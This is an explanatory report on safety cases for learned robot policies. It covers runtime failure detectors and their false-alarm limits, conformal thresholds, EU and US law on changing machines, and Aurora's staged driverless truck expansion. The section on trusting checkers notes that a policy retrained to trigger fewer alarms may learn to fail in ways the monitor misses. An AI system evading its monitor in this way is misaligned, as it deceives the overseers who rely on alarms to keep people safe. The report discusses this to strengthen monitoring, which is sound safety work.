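Engineers write a safety case before the robot does the work, so its claims are predictions. Some are easy to refute, such as the claim that the warehouse robot stops within 0.8 metres, which a single stop of 0.9 metres would disprove. The limit of one serious injury per million hours is much harder to test in service. Even if the true rate were ten times the limit, ten robots working day and night for a year (87,600 hours in total) would have a 42% chance of injuring nobody seriously.

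The case should therefore list with each claim an observation that would put the claim in doubt and is likely to appear before anyone gets hurt. These observations can concern the robot's surroundings, what the policy is doing at that moment, or patterns that emerge only over many robots and many weeks.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to show that the machine detects the boundary of its operating context. A light meter or barcode reader can check a written condition. For conditions nobody has written down, developers use novelty detectors, which compare the policy's current inputs with those from earlier successful runs.

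*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two neural networks to detect unfamiliar observations. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The other is trained to reproduce those numbers on observations from successful runs. It is less accurate on observations unlike those, so the gap between the two lists measures novelty. Both networks take the policy's own encoding of the camera image as input, which makes the score more sensitive to changes that affect the policy.

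Unfamiliar conditions often do no harm. *EqC* (2026) points out that novelty detectors flag unfamiliar runs that the policy handles competently, which leads people to take over needlessly. One detector that Römer and colleagues tested for comparison flagged 76% of successful runs. Robots also fail in familiar conditions, for example when an object slips or small errors accumulate. Some changes are invisible at first. In one test, Römer and colleagues twisted a rope about its own axis before a robot folded it. The first images looked normal, and the difference showed only when the robot laid one end down and the rope sprang back.

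*EqC* counts an alarm on an unfamiliar but successful run as a mistake. Such an alarm can still be useful for a safety case, because the run took place in conditions that the case may not cover, and one success is little evidence that the robot is safe in them. An operator can have the robot record these runs for an engineer to review, and have it stop only when there is also a sign of failure or a person nearby.

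### Detecting a policy that is about to fail

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for VLAs that reads the numbers inside the model just before they become an action. A small network, trained on runs that people have labelled as successes or failures, turns those numbers into a score for how likely the run is to fail. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision. It was tested on a real Franka arm running π0-FAST, a variant of π0, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, ten of which were used for training. A randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success 87% of the time on the ten training tasks but only 64% of the time on the other three, where guessing would give 50%.

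The detector from Römer and colleagues needs no examples of failure. It combines the novelty score with an uncertainty score, which measures how widely a batch of the policy's possible next movements scatters. It raises an alarm only if both scores stay high over recent steps. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that breaks the model's internal numbers down into features with names such as "gripper closing next", and raises an alarm when these depart from their usual pattern.

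| Real-robot task | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a rope (Römer and colleagues) | At least 70% | At most 30% | 33% of the maximum run time |
| Push a chair under a table (Römer and colleagues) | At least 92% | At most 8% | 27% of the maximum run time |
| Put a pot and its lid on a stove (Ahmed and colleagues) | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | Median 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |

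(The limits in the first two rows follow from the reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Each task had 20 test runs.)

On the stove task, the alarm came about two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, but the operator usually stopped it about two seconds after something had gone wrong. The alarm therefore came roughly when the failure began. Two seconds is long enough for the warehouse robot, which needs half a second to react and stop from 1 m/s, but hardly long enough for a remote operator to look at a screen and decide. The stove figures also come from the best of several variants, and Ahmed and colleagues could not distinguish their main monitors from chance on the real robot. With 3 misses in 11 failures, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 56%.

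An operator who buys a policy as a sealed program cannot read its internal values. *RAFAIL* (2026) does not need them because it tracks relationships between the objects that matter to a task. Its balanced accuracy on three real tasks was 73.4%, against 65.2% for the best alternative tested. *Sentinel*, a monitor described in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks for erratic actions and uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. It detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

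False alarms are a serious problem because most tasks succeed. Suppose the warehouse robot fails 10 tasks in 1,000. The table uses the average rates that Römer and colleagues measured over five tasks, three of them simulated.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught, out of 10 | Needless alarms, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals, constant threshold | 6 | About 130 |
| Both signals, threshold that varies during the run | 9 | About 350 |
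| Either signal, constant threshold | 9 | About 560 |
| Either signal, varying threshold | 10 | About 940 |

Most of the test runs took place in deliberately altered conditions, so a warehouse where conditions rarely change might see fewer needless alarms. But staff who get dozens of needless alarms for every real failure will soon stop investigating them.

These detectors also flag task failure, not harm. If a robot is told to put solvent beside a heater and does so successfully, the policy's internal state may look normal.

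### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the score above which the alarm triggers, using scores from past successful runs and without assuming they follow a particular distribution.

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 19 packing tasks, and engineers record the detector's highest score during each. The largest of these peaks is 0.62, so they set the alarm to sound above that score. If the next successful run comes from the same distribution as the others, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest and causing a false alarm.

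In general, with M successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate δ, the engineers rank the peaks from lowest to highest and use the one at position

k = (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 runs and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the rank k is larger than the number of runs M, there are too few runs to guarantee the rate. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each real task, which is too few to guarantee a rate below 1 in 11. *SAFE* uses a version of this method whose threshold changes during a run.

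The guarantee limits false alarms only. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it too, while missing nearly every failure.

The false-alarm guarantee also depends on the new run coming from the same distribution as the old ones. If a new lamp raises the peak scores of successful runs to 0.7, the robot will stop on almost all of them. If the lamp lowers the scores of failing runs, the detector will miss more of them without any sign of trouble. Römer and colleagues set their constant threshold for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, yet it flagged 13% of successful runs, most of them in altered conditions. They also calibrated on the same runs they had used for training, which the proof does not strictly allow. *SAFE* calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the permitted rate in three of five sets of experiments.

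*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a real arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With π0, the detector scored 0.41, while flagging every run would have scored 0.73. Flagging every run gets a high F1 when most runs fail, as they did here, but the detector's score is still poor. Adding runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration raised its score to 0.54 with π0, and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST, where flagging every run scored 0.77.

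Such additions prepare a detector for changes like those engineers thought of. The threshold is therefore evidence carried over from earlier stages, like any other, and after each expansion it should not count until engineers have recalibrated it with runs from the new stage.

### What a checker needs before anyone can trust it

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot policies, meaning anything that scores how well a robot behaved or is behaving. It sorts them by who or what supplies the judgment.

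| Source of judgment | Warehouse example | What trust in it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A supervisor who takes over | Attention at the right moment, and judgments that other people would share |
| A written rule | A speed limit near people | A rule, sensor readings and a model of the robot's motion that match reality |
| A separate trained model | A vision-language model that checks camera images | Measured accuracy on this robot, in these conditions |
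| The policy's own signals | The *SAFE* detector | Evidence that the signals follow real success and not just the policy's confidence |

The main finding is that a verdict is weaker evidence the less effort it takes and the earlier and more often it is made. A person can best judge whether the robot achieved the task's purpose, but can't do so every tenth of a second. The policy's own signals take almost no extra computation, but a failure can still score well if it resembles the policy's training data.

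The evidence needed for a verifier also depends on its use. To rank two policies, it only has to be right on average. Wan and colleagues set a much stricter standard for a verifier that decides whether an action may go ahead. It must be fast, and it must not wrongly accept any group of inputs that a policy could learn to produce. This matters if a developer retrains the policy to cause fewer alarms, because the policy may learn to fail in ways the monitor misses. The alarm rate would then fall just as it would after a real improvement. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the retrained policy with verifiers that weren't used in its training. They also ask researchers to search for inputs that a verifier wrongly accepts and to report what they find. Nobody has yet done this for a learned robot verifier.

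### Watching the fleet

The safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires work over days and months. An indicator is most useful when it belongs to a single claim, because engineers then know which part of the argument to reopen. Besides the count of untrained visitors, stage B of the warehouse could use these:

| Claim | Indicator | Level that raises doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops within 0.8 m | Longest stop each week | 0.75 m |
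| It does not injure anyone by striking them | Distance at which it first detects an approaching person | Under 1.4 m at a speed of 1 m/s |
| Nobody restarts it while a person is in danger | Restarts with someone inside the separation distance | One |

The level for the first claim is stricter than the claim itself, so worn brakes should show up while the claim is still true.

Operators can check claims about rare injuries by counting near misses. A near miss is an event that would have hurt somebody if one circumstance had been different, such as a robot stopping a hand's breadth from a worker who has stepped backwards. The stage B case puts the risk of striking someone at 0.3 serious injuries per million hours. If the engineers expect a hundred near misses for each such injury, the case predicts 3 near misses in 100,000 hours, which a hundred robots complete in six weeks. If that prediction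 is right, the chance of seven or more is about 3%. But the hundred-to-one ratio is a guess, and the count depends on people reporting what they see. They may stop reporting after a manager reprimands somebody, so automatic logs are better where the robot's sensors can detect near misses.

The robot can always log how often its safety layer intervenes. A rise in interventions gives the layer's person detector more chances to miss somebody, though it does not make hardware faults in the layer more likely. If the detector misses one dangerous approach in 10,000 and such approaches occur twice in 100 hours, people go unprotected twice per million hours. Tripling the approaches raises that to six times. A fall in interventions also needs investigating, because either a blind sensor or a better policy can cause it.

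### From an alarm back to service

Detecting a problem protects people only if something is done about it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore separates evidence that a robot detects failures from evidence that it hands over decisions and that it recovers afterwards. When a safety case no longer holds, the operator should pause, shrink the domain to what the evidence still covers, repair the argument, and treat any return to the lost part of the domain as an expansion. The operator should write down in advance which readings trigger a pause, because once the robots are doing useful work, it is easy to find an innocent explanation for an odd reading.

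Suppose ten warehouse robots are in stage B, each doing 12 tasks an hour, and the safety layer steps in twice per 100 hours. A supplier then starts shipping one of the 40 known products in a soft bag instead of a box. The barcode is the same, so the warehouse software treats the bag as a known object. Over the next 1,000 hours of work, the safety layer steps in 60 times, compared with 20 at the old rate.

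Chance cannot plausibly explain that tripling, but it could if there were only one robot working 100 hours a week. Tripling would then mean 6 interventions a week instead of 2, and chance alone would produce 6 or more in 1.7% of weeks, or nearly once a year.

The supervisor pauses all ten robots because nobody knows the cause yet. In the logs, bags account for only 600 of the 12,000 tasks but 42 of the 60 interventions. The intervention rate was 7% for bags and 0.16% for everything else, and the second figure is about the same as before. So the operator can shrink the domain by removing the bags' barcode from the robots' list, and return the robots to work on the other 39 products.

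A smaller domain can still be unsafe. Staff now have to fetch the bags by hand and may walk among the robots more often than the case assumes. The engineers have to check this before restarting, or move the bags to an aisle where no robot works.

In 30 of the 42 interventions, the layer slowed the arm, as designed, because a bag had slipped and the policy snatched at it. In the other 12, it stopped the robot because a bag hung in front of the laser scanner and registered as an obstacle. Nobody was near the robot, but a bag in that position can hide a person from the scanner, which puts claim 1, about striking people, in doubt. The evidence for claims 4, 5 and 6, about grip, dropped objects and choosing the right object, never included bags either.

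If the engineers retrained the policy on bags, they would have to recheck most of the evidence about its behaviour with the other 39 products. A rigid tray under each bag is a better fix because it keeps the scanner clear and gives the gripper something firm to hold. The engineers also add a previously unrecorded assumption to the safety case, that products with the same barcode have the same packaging, and start counting interventions separately for each product.

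Bags on trays are then added to the operating domain through the same eight steps as any other expansion. The data from the bad week helped to find the fault, but they are not evidence that the repair works, because none of those bags was on a tray.

### Does a learned monitor need its own safety case?

How much argument a monitor needs depends on what the main case claims for it. A monitor that can only stop the robot needs little argument if no claim relies on it, as with learned perception in the safety layer. The engineers still have to show that the extra stops are harmless. At 12 tasks an hour, a false-alarm rate of 5% per task means a needless stop about every 100 minutes, and restarting the robot after each one is a hazard.

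If a safety case relies on a monitor to reduce risk, for example by permitting free-form instructions because a detector will halt dangerous acts, it needs a separate argument that the monitor works. That argument could be a component safety case like those AMLAS produces. The total risk must then include the monitor's miss rate, which may justify only a small reduction in the estimated risk. The detector on the stove task had an upper bound of 56% on its miss rate, so a case could count on it to catch only 44% of failures, and only on that task.

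Retraining the policy also undermines this argument. The *SAFE* detector and the monitor of Ahmed and colleagues both read the policy's internal numbers, which change with its parameters, so each new version needs a newly calibrated monitor. Otherwise the monitor is least reliable when the new version is first deployed, which is when the operator most needs it. A monitor like *RAFAIL* doesn't depend on those numbers.

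The monitor's case is also a prediction, so it needs checking too. In practice, people can check it against outcomes, which avoids an endless series of monitors. They have to include a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm, because reviewing only the alarms will never reveal a miss. Reviewers also make mistakes, and Wan and colleagues note that studies rarely report how many. Having two people label the same runs independently gives at least a rough measure of these mistakes.

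## What does the law require when a machine changes?

European machinery law, the published ISO standards for industrial robots and United States workplace law do not require a safety case. UL 4600 does, but it is voluntary. European machinery law requires a risk assessment and imposes duties when a machine changes in certain ways. Some expansions of a robot's operating domain would void much of its safety case but trigger few of those duties.

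The main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It generally covers industrial robots. It excludes household appliances that fall under EU law on electrical or radio equipment, so the maker of a home robot first has to work out whether this exclusion applies.

### Duties before the robot starts work

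The duties fall on the manufacturer, which includes a company that builds a robot for its own use. Before selling the robot or putting it into service, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, compile technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment and sign a declaration. The declaration states that the manufacturer has demonstrated that the robot meets the requirements. It resembles the top claim of a safety case, with the test reports in the documentation as evidence. But the regulation does not require a structured argument connecting the evidence to the claim, so a reviewer may have to work out why a test shows that a requirement is met.

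The risk assessment required by the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) follows the same five actions as ISO 12100. It must also include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of the machine's "self-evolving behaviour or logic". One of the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret its articles, extends this to software updates that the manufacturer already foresees.

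A developer who plans stage C of the warehouse example therefore has to assess the risks of glass and spoken instructions before selling the stage A robot. A staged safety case lets the developer postpone those questions. The developer can meet the legal requirement and still use a staged safety case by concluding in the early assessment that glass is too dangerous for now, and recording what they would have to show before permitting it.

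The regulation also sets requirements for the control system, some of which apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

| Requirement | Machines covered |
|---|---|
| The risk assessment fixes the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning | All |
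| A log records interventions and each version of the safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload | All |
| The machine does not act beyond its "defined task and movement space" | Self-evolving |
| Software-based safety systems record data on their safety decisions, and the data are kept for one year | Self-evolving |
| People can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe | Self-evolving |

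A boundary controller can enforce the movement space. The task is harder to define, and the regulation does not specify how narrowly the manufacturer must define it. The manufacturer could write "moves listed goods from shelves to boxes", which excludes almost everything dangerous, or "helps warehouse staff", which excludes almost nothing. But a broader definition requires a larger risk assessment, because the assessment has to cover the whole intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.

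The five-year log covers safety software, which need not include the learned policy. A separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence of any change to its installed software or configuration, but sets no retention period. Three years after an update, investigators could still find out which safety software the robot had been running, but perhaps not which policy. The logs exist so that national authorities can check conformity, and the regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them.

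### When the operator becomes the manufacturer

For a robot already in service, the main rule about change is Article 3(16), which defines a "substantial modification". A change is substantial only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Somebody modifies the machine, by physical or digital means, after it has gone on sale or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the modification.
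3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. Consumers who modify a robot for their own use are exempt. The table shows how the definition applies to four changes that a warehouse operator might make but the manufacturer did not plan.

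| Change | New hazard or higher risk? | New protection of the kind listed? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fence and add sensors that detect people | Yes | Yes, the safety control system has to process their signals | Yes |
| Fit a longer arm, and ballast to stop the robot tipping | Yes | Yes, for stability | Yes |
| Retrain the policy to take spoken instructions | Yes | Probably none | Probably not |
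| Put glass jars on the shelves | Yes | None, and nobody has modified the robot | No |

The definition fits the first two changes, which resemble changes to older machinery, where a new danger usually required a guard or a stronger frame. It fits semantic hazards poorly. A retrained policy might put solvent beside a heater, but no light curtain would prevent that, so the fourth condition is not met. Locking the solvent in a cabinet would not meet the condition either, because the safety control system does not change. The fourth condition also gives operators a motive to conclude that a change needs no new protection, since they then avoid the manufacturer's duties.

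Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* warns that a company that fine-tunes a robot's model or changes its purpose may become its manufacturer through a substantial modification. This can happen only if the new behaviour also requires guards, protective devices or structural measures. Importers and distributors take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a robot in a way that might affect its compliance, even if none of these measures is needed. A dealer who installs a retrained policy before reselling a robot could therefore acquire duties that a warehouse installing the same policy itself would not.

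The operator who puts glass on the shelves still has duties as an employer. Separate EU directives require employers to assess risks to their workers and provide equipment suited to the work. These duties apply to changes in the surroundings as well as in the machine, but they do not lead to a new conformity assessment of the robot.

### Changes the manufacturer planned

Suppose the developer planned all three stages from the start and sends policy version 2 to the warehouse as an update. The update is not a substantial modification, however much risk it adds, because the manufacturer planned it. Other duties still apply:

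- The original risk assessment must have covered the update. A developer who calls an update "planned" should be able to point to documents from the time of sale that describe it.
- Robots sold with version 2 already installed must meet the essential requirements in that form. The manufacturer has to take account of design changes during series production and keep the declaration up to date.
- If the manufacturer has reason to believe that robots already sold do not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. If they also present a risk, it must inform the national authorities.
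- The rules on logging apply to planned and unplanned changes alike.

An update to a learned policy is difficult to assess in advance because the new parameters do not exist yet. The developer can assess whatever stays the same across versions, such as the speed limit, the boundary and the stopping distance. For the policy's behaviour within those limits, the developer can only describe the update's purpose, the hazards it may introduce and the tests it will have to pass.

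A single sentence in the original assessment, such as "later versions may handle further goods", should not be enough, because it names no hazard to assess. But the regulation does not specify how detailed a plan must be or expressly require an independent review before a planned update goes out. It also sets no numerical limit on the total risk after several updates. A developer who wants those protections has to put them in a safety case voluntarily.

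### Third-party assessment and "self-evolving" behaviour

The regulation lets most manufacturers assess conformity themselves, and industrial robots are not on its list of exceptions. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), an outside assessment is compulsory for six categories, two of which concern machine learning: safety components sold separately that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and machines with such systems built in.

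The outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. Manufacturers can have it examine a representative design, approve their whole quality system or verify each unit. After a design examination, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any change that may affect compliance and obtain further approval. This rule is stricter than the one for robots that manufacturers assess themselves.

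The compulsory assessment of a built-in system covers only that system. If a learned person detector triggers a robot's protective stop, the notified body has to examine the detector but not the VLA that moves the arm. If the safety layer contains no machine learning, neither category applies, even if a learned model chooses every movement.

This arrangement gives manufacturers an incentive to build a conventional safety layer, because doing so saves them the cost of an outside assessment. But no outsider has to check how they handle semantic hazards, which the layer does not cover.

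The exemption may be narrower than it looks, because safety functions include more than stops and speed limits. Suppose a manufacturer relies in its risk assessment on a vision-language model to block dangerous instructions. If the model fails, the risk rises, so machine learning appears to be ensuring a safety function. To avoid the outside assessment, the manufacturer would then have to control the hazard another way, such as by returning to a fixed list of commands.

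The legal requirements depend largely on what "self-evolving" means. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition. The term could be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep learning in service, or broadly, to cover any trained model, including one whose parameters never change after release.

The wording supports the narrow reading, because "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches" if it covered every trained model. The regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase", and a recital describes machines that can learn to perform new actions.

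The purpose of the list supports the broad reading. A category belongs among those with compulsory assessment if it presents a serious risk and, for example, lacks harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance) or leaves existing methods of risk assessment uncertain. Both are true of a neural network that detects people, whether or not it is still learning. The law firm Gowling WLG adopts the broad reading in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) and expects any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions to need a notified body. But the article then describes systems that adapt and learn during operation, which is the narrow sense.

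The table shows how the two readings affect robots whose models do not learn in service.

| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a learned policy behind a conventional safety layer | Manufacturer assesses it | Manufacturer assesses it, but the limit on task and movement space applies |
| Robot with a learned person detector built into its safety layer | Manufacturer assesses it | Notified body assesses the detector |
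| The same detector, sold separately | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover it fully | Notified body |

The last row differs from the one above because devices that detect people are on a second list. Manufacturers of products on that list may assess conformity themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. The dispute over "self-evolving" may therefore make little difference for a separately sold detector until better standards exist.

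A Commission guide might settle the matter in practice, though it will not be legally binding. In its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026), the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the guide, reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions and slow progress on substantial modification. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four partial chapters on November 5, 2026, including one on protection against tampering and the five-year log. In October, the drafters had still not agreed on AI safety functions. A manufacturer with a learned safety function would be wise to plan for a notified body, because adding an outside assessment late could delay a release by months.

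### The AI Act no longer applies directly

Machinery was also due to come under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, removed it from their direct scope. The Commission now has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a form of detailed legislation that Parliament and the member states empower it to adopt. The new requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. (The EU's consolidated text of the Machinery Regulation dated May 29, 2026 does not include this change.)

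Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists the duties that the new requirements must reflect, including risk management, data governance, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring and incident reporting would bring the law closer to a safety case that somebody keeps checking after release. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI in their machines complies.

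The legislators' stated reason was that the two laws might overlap and that machinery is specific enough to need its own rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European policy on occupational risks, says a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. The idea came late, as the title of the Commission's original proposal mentions the AI Act and an aviation law but not the Machinery Regulation, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

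In Social Europe, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object to the change. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the Act's safeguards, and that standards cannot replace legal duties in the meantime. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker and leaves no record from which the driver or a safety representative could learn why.

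The same regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all AI in products to August 2, 2028, so keeping machinery under those rules would not have made them apply to a forklift any sooner. This weakens the objection about delay. The unions' concern about completeness is stronger, because the AI Act's rules would have taken effect without further legislation, whereas the new ones depend on what the Commission writes and whether it finishes in time. The Machinery Regulation will require the forklift to store a year of data on its safety decisions if its braking system counts as self-evolving, but only the authorities could demand to see the data.

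Ståhl and Romani also fear that lawmakers will narrow the term "safety component" until it excludes systems like the forklift's brakes. The definition adopted in July is not that narrow. It covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any component whose failure endangers people. A VLA could qualify under the second part, since a robot can hurt somebody when its policy fails.

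A safety component counts as high-risk only if the product that contains it requires third-party assessment. A robot with a learned policy behind a conventional safety layer does not require one, so its policy would also be exempt from the requirements due in 2028. The undefined word "self-evolving" therefore helps determine who assesses a robot, whether its task needs a defined limit and whether the new AI requirements will apply.

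### Standards for arms and humanoids

Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's minutes describe a review of about 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation, with restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements such as those on AI.

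ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. In the 2025 edition, Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the space around it. The edition also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, such as limits on contact force. It treats collaboration as a feature of the application because an arm that is safe to touch when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife.

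This makes Part 2 better suited to expansions than the definition of substantial modification. Adding glass jars to the shelves changes the application even though the robot is the same, so a company that follows the standard has to reconsider its risk assessment. But the measures in the standard are mostly stops, guards and physical limits, which don't cover semantic hazards.

Robots that must balance will have a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, due around mid-2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that, according to a guide, none of five planned ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots had been published. For about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, makers of humanoids will therefore probably have to work directly from its general requirements, which suit machines that stand still when switched off.

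| General requirement | Difficulty for a humanoid |
|---|---|
| The machine must be stable enough not to fall over | It stays up only while its controller and motors work |
| After a normal stop, the energy supply to the motors must be cut | It may fall unless it has crouched first |
| An emergency stop must be as quick as possible without creating additional risks | Cutting the power at once may drop the robot on somebody |
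| A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation | It cannot crouch under power |

The regulation gives manufacturers some flexibility. A machine that has to keep its motors powered at standstill for operational reasons may do so as long as something monitors the stop. An emergency stop may trigger protective movements, which could include a crouch. Where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A humanoid's maker could rely on that provision for power failures, but would have to explain why a wheeled base, or a zone that people cannot enter, would not be better. A safety case would be a good place for that explanation, though nobody is obliged to write one.

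Even the general standard, ISO 12100, is in dispute. At the expert group's meeting in April 2026, France argued that the draft revision conflicts with the regulation because it would permit alternatives to physical guards where guards are impractical. Members agreed that the draft needed improvement. Depending on the outcome, makers of fenceless robots may find that a protective measure permitted by the ISO standard does not satisfy European law.

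### Workplace law in the United States

In the United States, the main duty falls on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Rules under the act require guards on dangerous machine parts and a procedure for shutting off and locking a machine's power during maintenance. No federal workplace standard is specific to robots, and an employer does not need federal approval to start using an industrial robot or give it a new task.

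One of these rules requires employers to retrain staff in the power-locking procedure when a change in machines or processes presents a new hazard. A much broader rule requires written procedures for managing change, including a safety review before each change, but it applies only to processes that involve highly hazardous chemicals. It would not ordinarily cover a company that moved its robots from a fenced cell to an open floor.

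Most expansions are covered only by the employer's general duty to deal with recognized hazards. Inspectors can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognized, and the American edition of ISO 10218 provides that evidence for the hazard of a robot arm striking people. It would be harder to show that employers recognize the danger of a robot misunderstanding a spoken instruction, at least before such a mistake has injured someone.

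## What happened where operators expanded in stages?

Two American companies, Aurora (driverless trucks) and Waymo (driverless taxis), have the fullest public record of staged expansion. Both have expanded their operating domains several times on public roads, where regulators, reporters and other drivers could watch. The companies themselves reported the mileages and test counts.

### Aurora's trucks

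Aurora's trucks made their first driverless runs on a single road, Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston, on April 27, 2025, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025). Later software releases let the trucks drive in new conditions. In July, Aurora (2025) announced night driving. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025) covered the third release, and Aurora (2026) announced the fourth on February 11, 2026.

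| Release | What it added | Driverless miles so far |
|---|---|---|
| First, April 2025 | Dallas to Houston, by day | None |
| Second, July 2025 | The same road at night | 20,000 (end of June) |
| Third, October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, about 600 miles | Over 100,000 |
| Fourth, February 2026 | Fort Worth to Phoenix, about 1,000 miles; rain, fog and heavy wind | 250,000 (January) |

The second release changed one condition on a road the trucks had already driven, and the third mainly changed the road. The fourth changed the road and the weather together, which makes interactions between conditions harder to find. Aurora ran more than four million tests before clearing the fourth release. How much these tests show depends on how Aurora spread them over the new conditions, but the announcement gives only the total, without the results or the share run in simulation. Nobody outside the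 company can use that total to calculate an upper confidence bound for, say, fog at night on the way to Phoenix.

Aurora says that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. This suggests that the company enforced its weather limits. It also shows how much a narrow domain can restrict a business, which creates strong commercial pressure to widen it.

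Aurora attributes none of the collisions in its first 250,000 driverless miles to its own system. If that is right, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of about one such collision per 83,000 miles. Those 250,000 miles are less than a thousandth of the 275 million death-free miles needed to compare death rates with the average American driver. Few of them can have been in rain or fog, because the trucks were not yet cleared for those conditions.

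Aurora kept counting its runs as driverless after it put a person back in the driver's seat. The truck maker Paccar had requested the change, which Aurora announced on May 16, 2025, less than three weeks after the first run. FreightWaves reported in October that Aurora was still waiting for new trucks that would run without this "partner-requested observer". A safety case for an empty cab can use the miles driven with an observer only if the observer never affected the driving. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Paccar's chief executive said in July 2026 that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks.

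Aurora avoided the difficulty by buying trucks from another maker, International. It launched them on July 22, 2026, with new sensors and computers and no observer. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) calls this a reboot of Aurora's driverless operations. Aurora (2026) says it first "closed" its safety case for the new truck and hardware. It was right to treat the change as a new stage even though the roads were the same. The nearly 440,000 driverless miles it had completed by the end of June came before the launch, and the new sensors change what the software receives, much as moving a camera does for a robot arm.

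Aurora also expects its fleet to grow from three driverless trucks in July 2025 to 200 by the end of 2026. In late October it had more than 20 built and ready to join the fleet, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026). If 200 trucks each drove 100,000 miles a year (an invented but plausible figure), they would match the mileage of Aurora's whole record to June in eight days. Any fault too rare to have appeared so far would then have far more chances to appear, and engineers would have little time to respond before it happened again.

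### What the regulators asked for

Trucks that run in Texas with no one on board still need a safety driver in California. The state lifted its ban on testing autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds on April 28, 2026, and in August it gave the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak. According to *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road* (Popa, 2026), the driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks may use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between destinations. The Teamsters union has asked a court to repeal the rules, arguing that the state did not study their economic impact as the law requires or properly weigh the risk to other road users.

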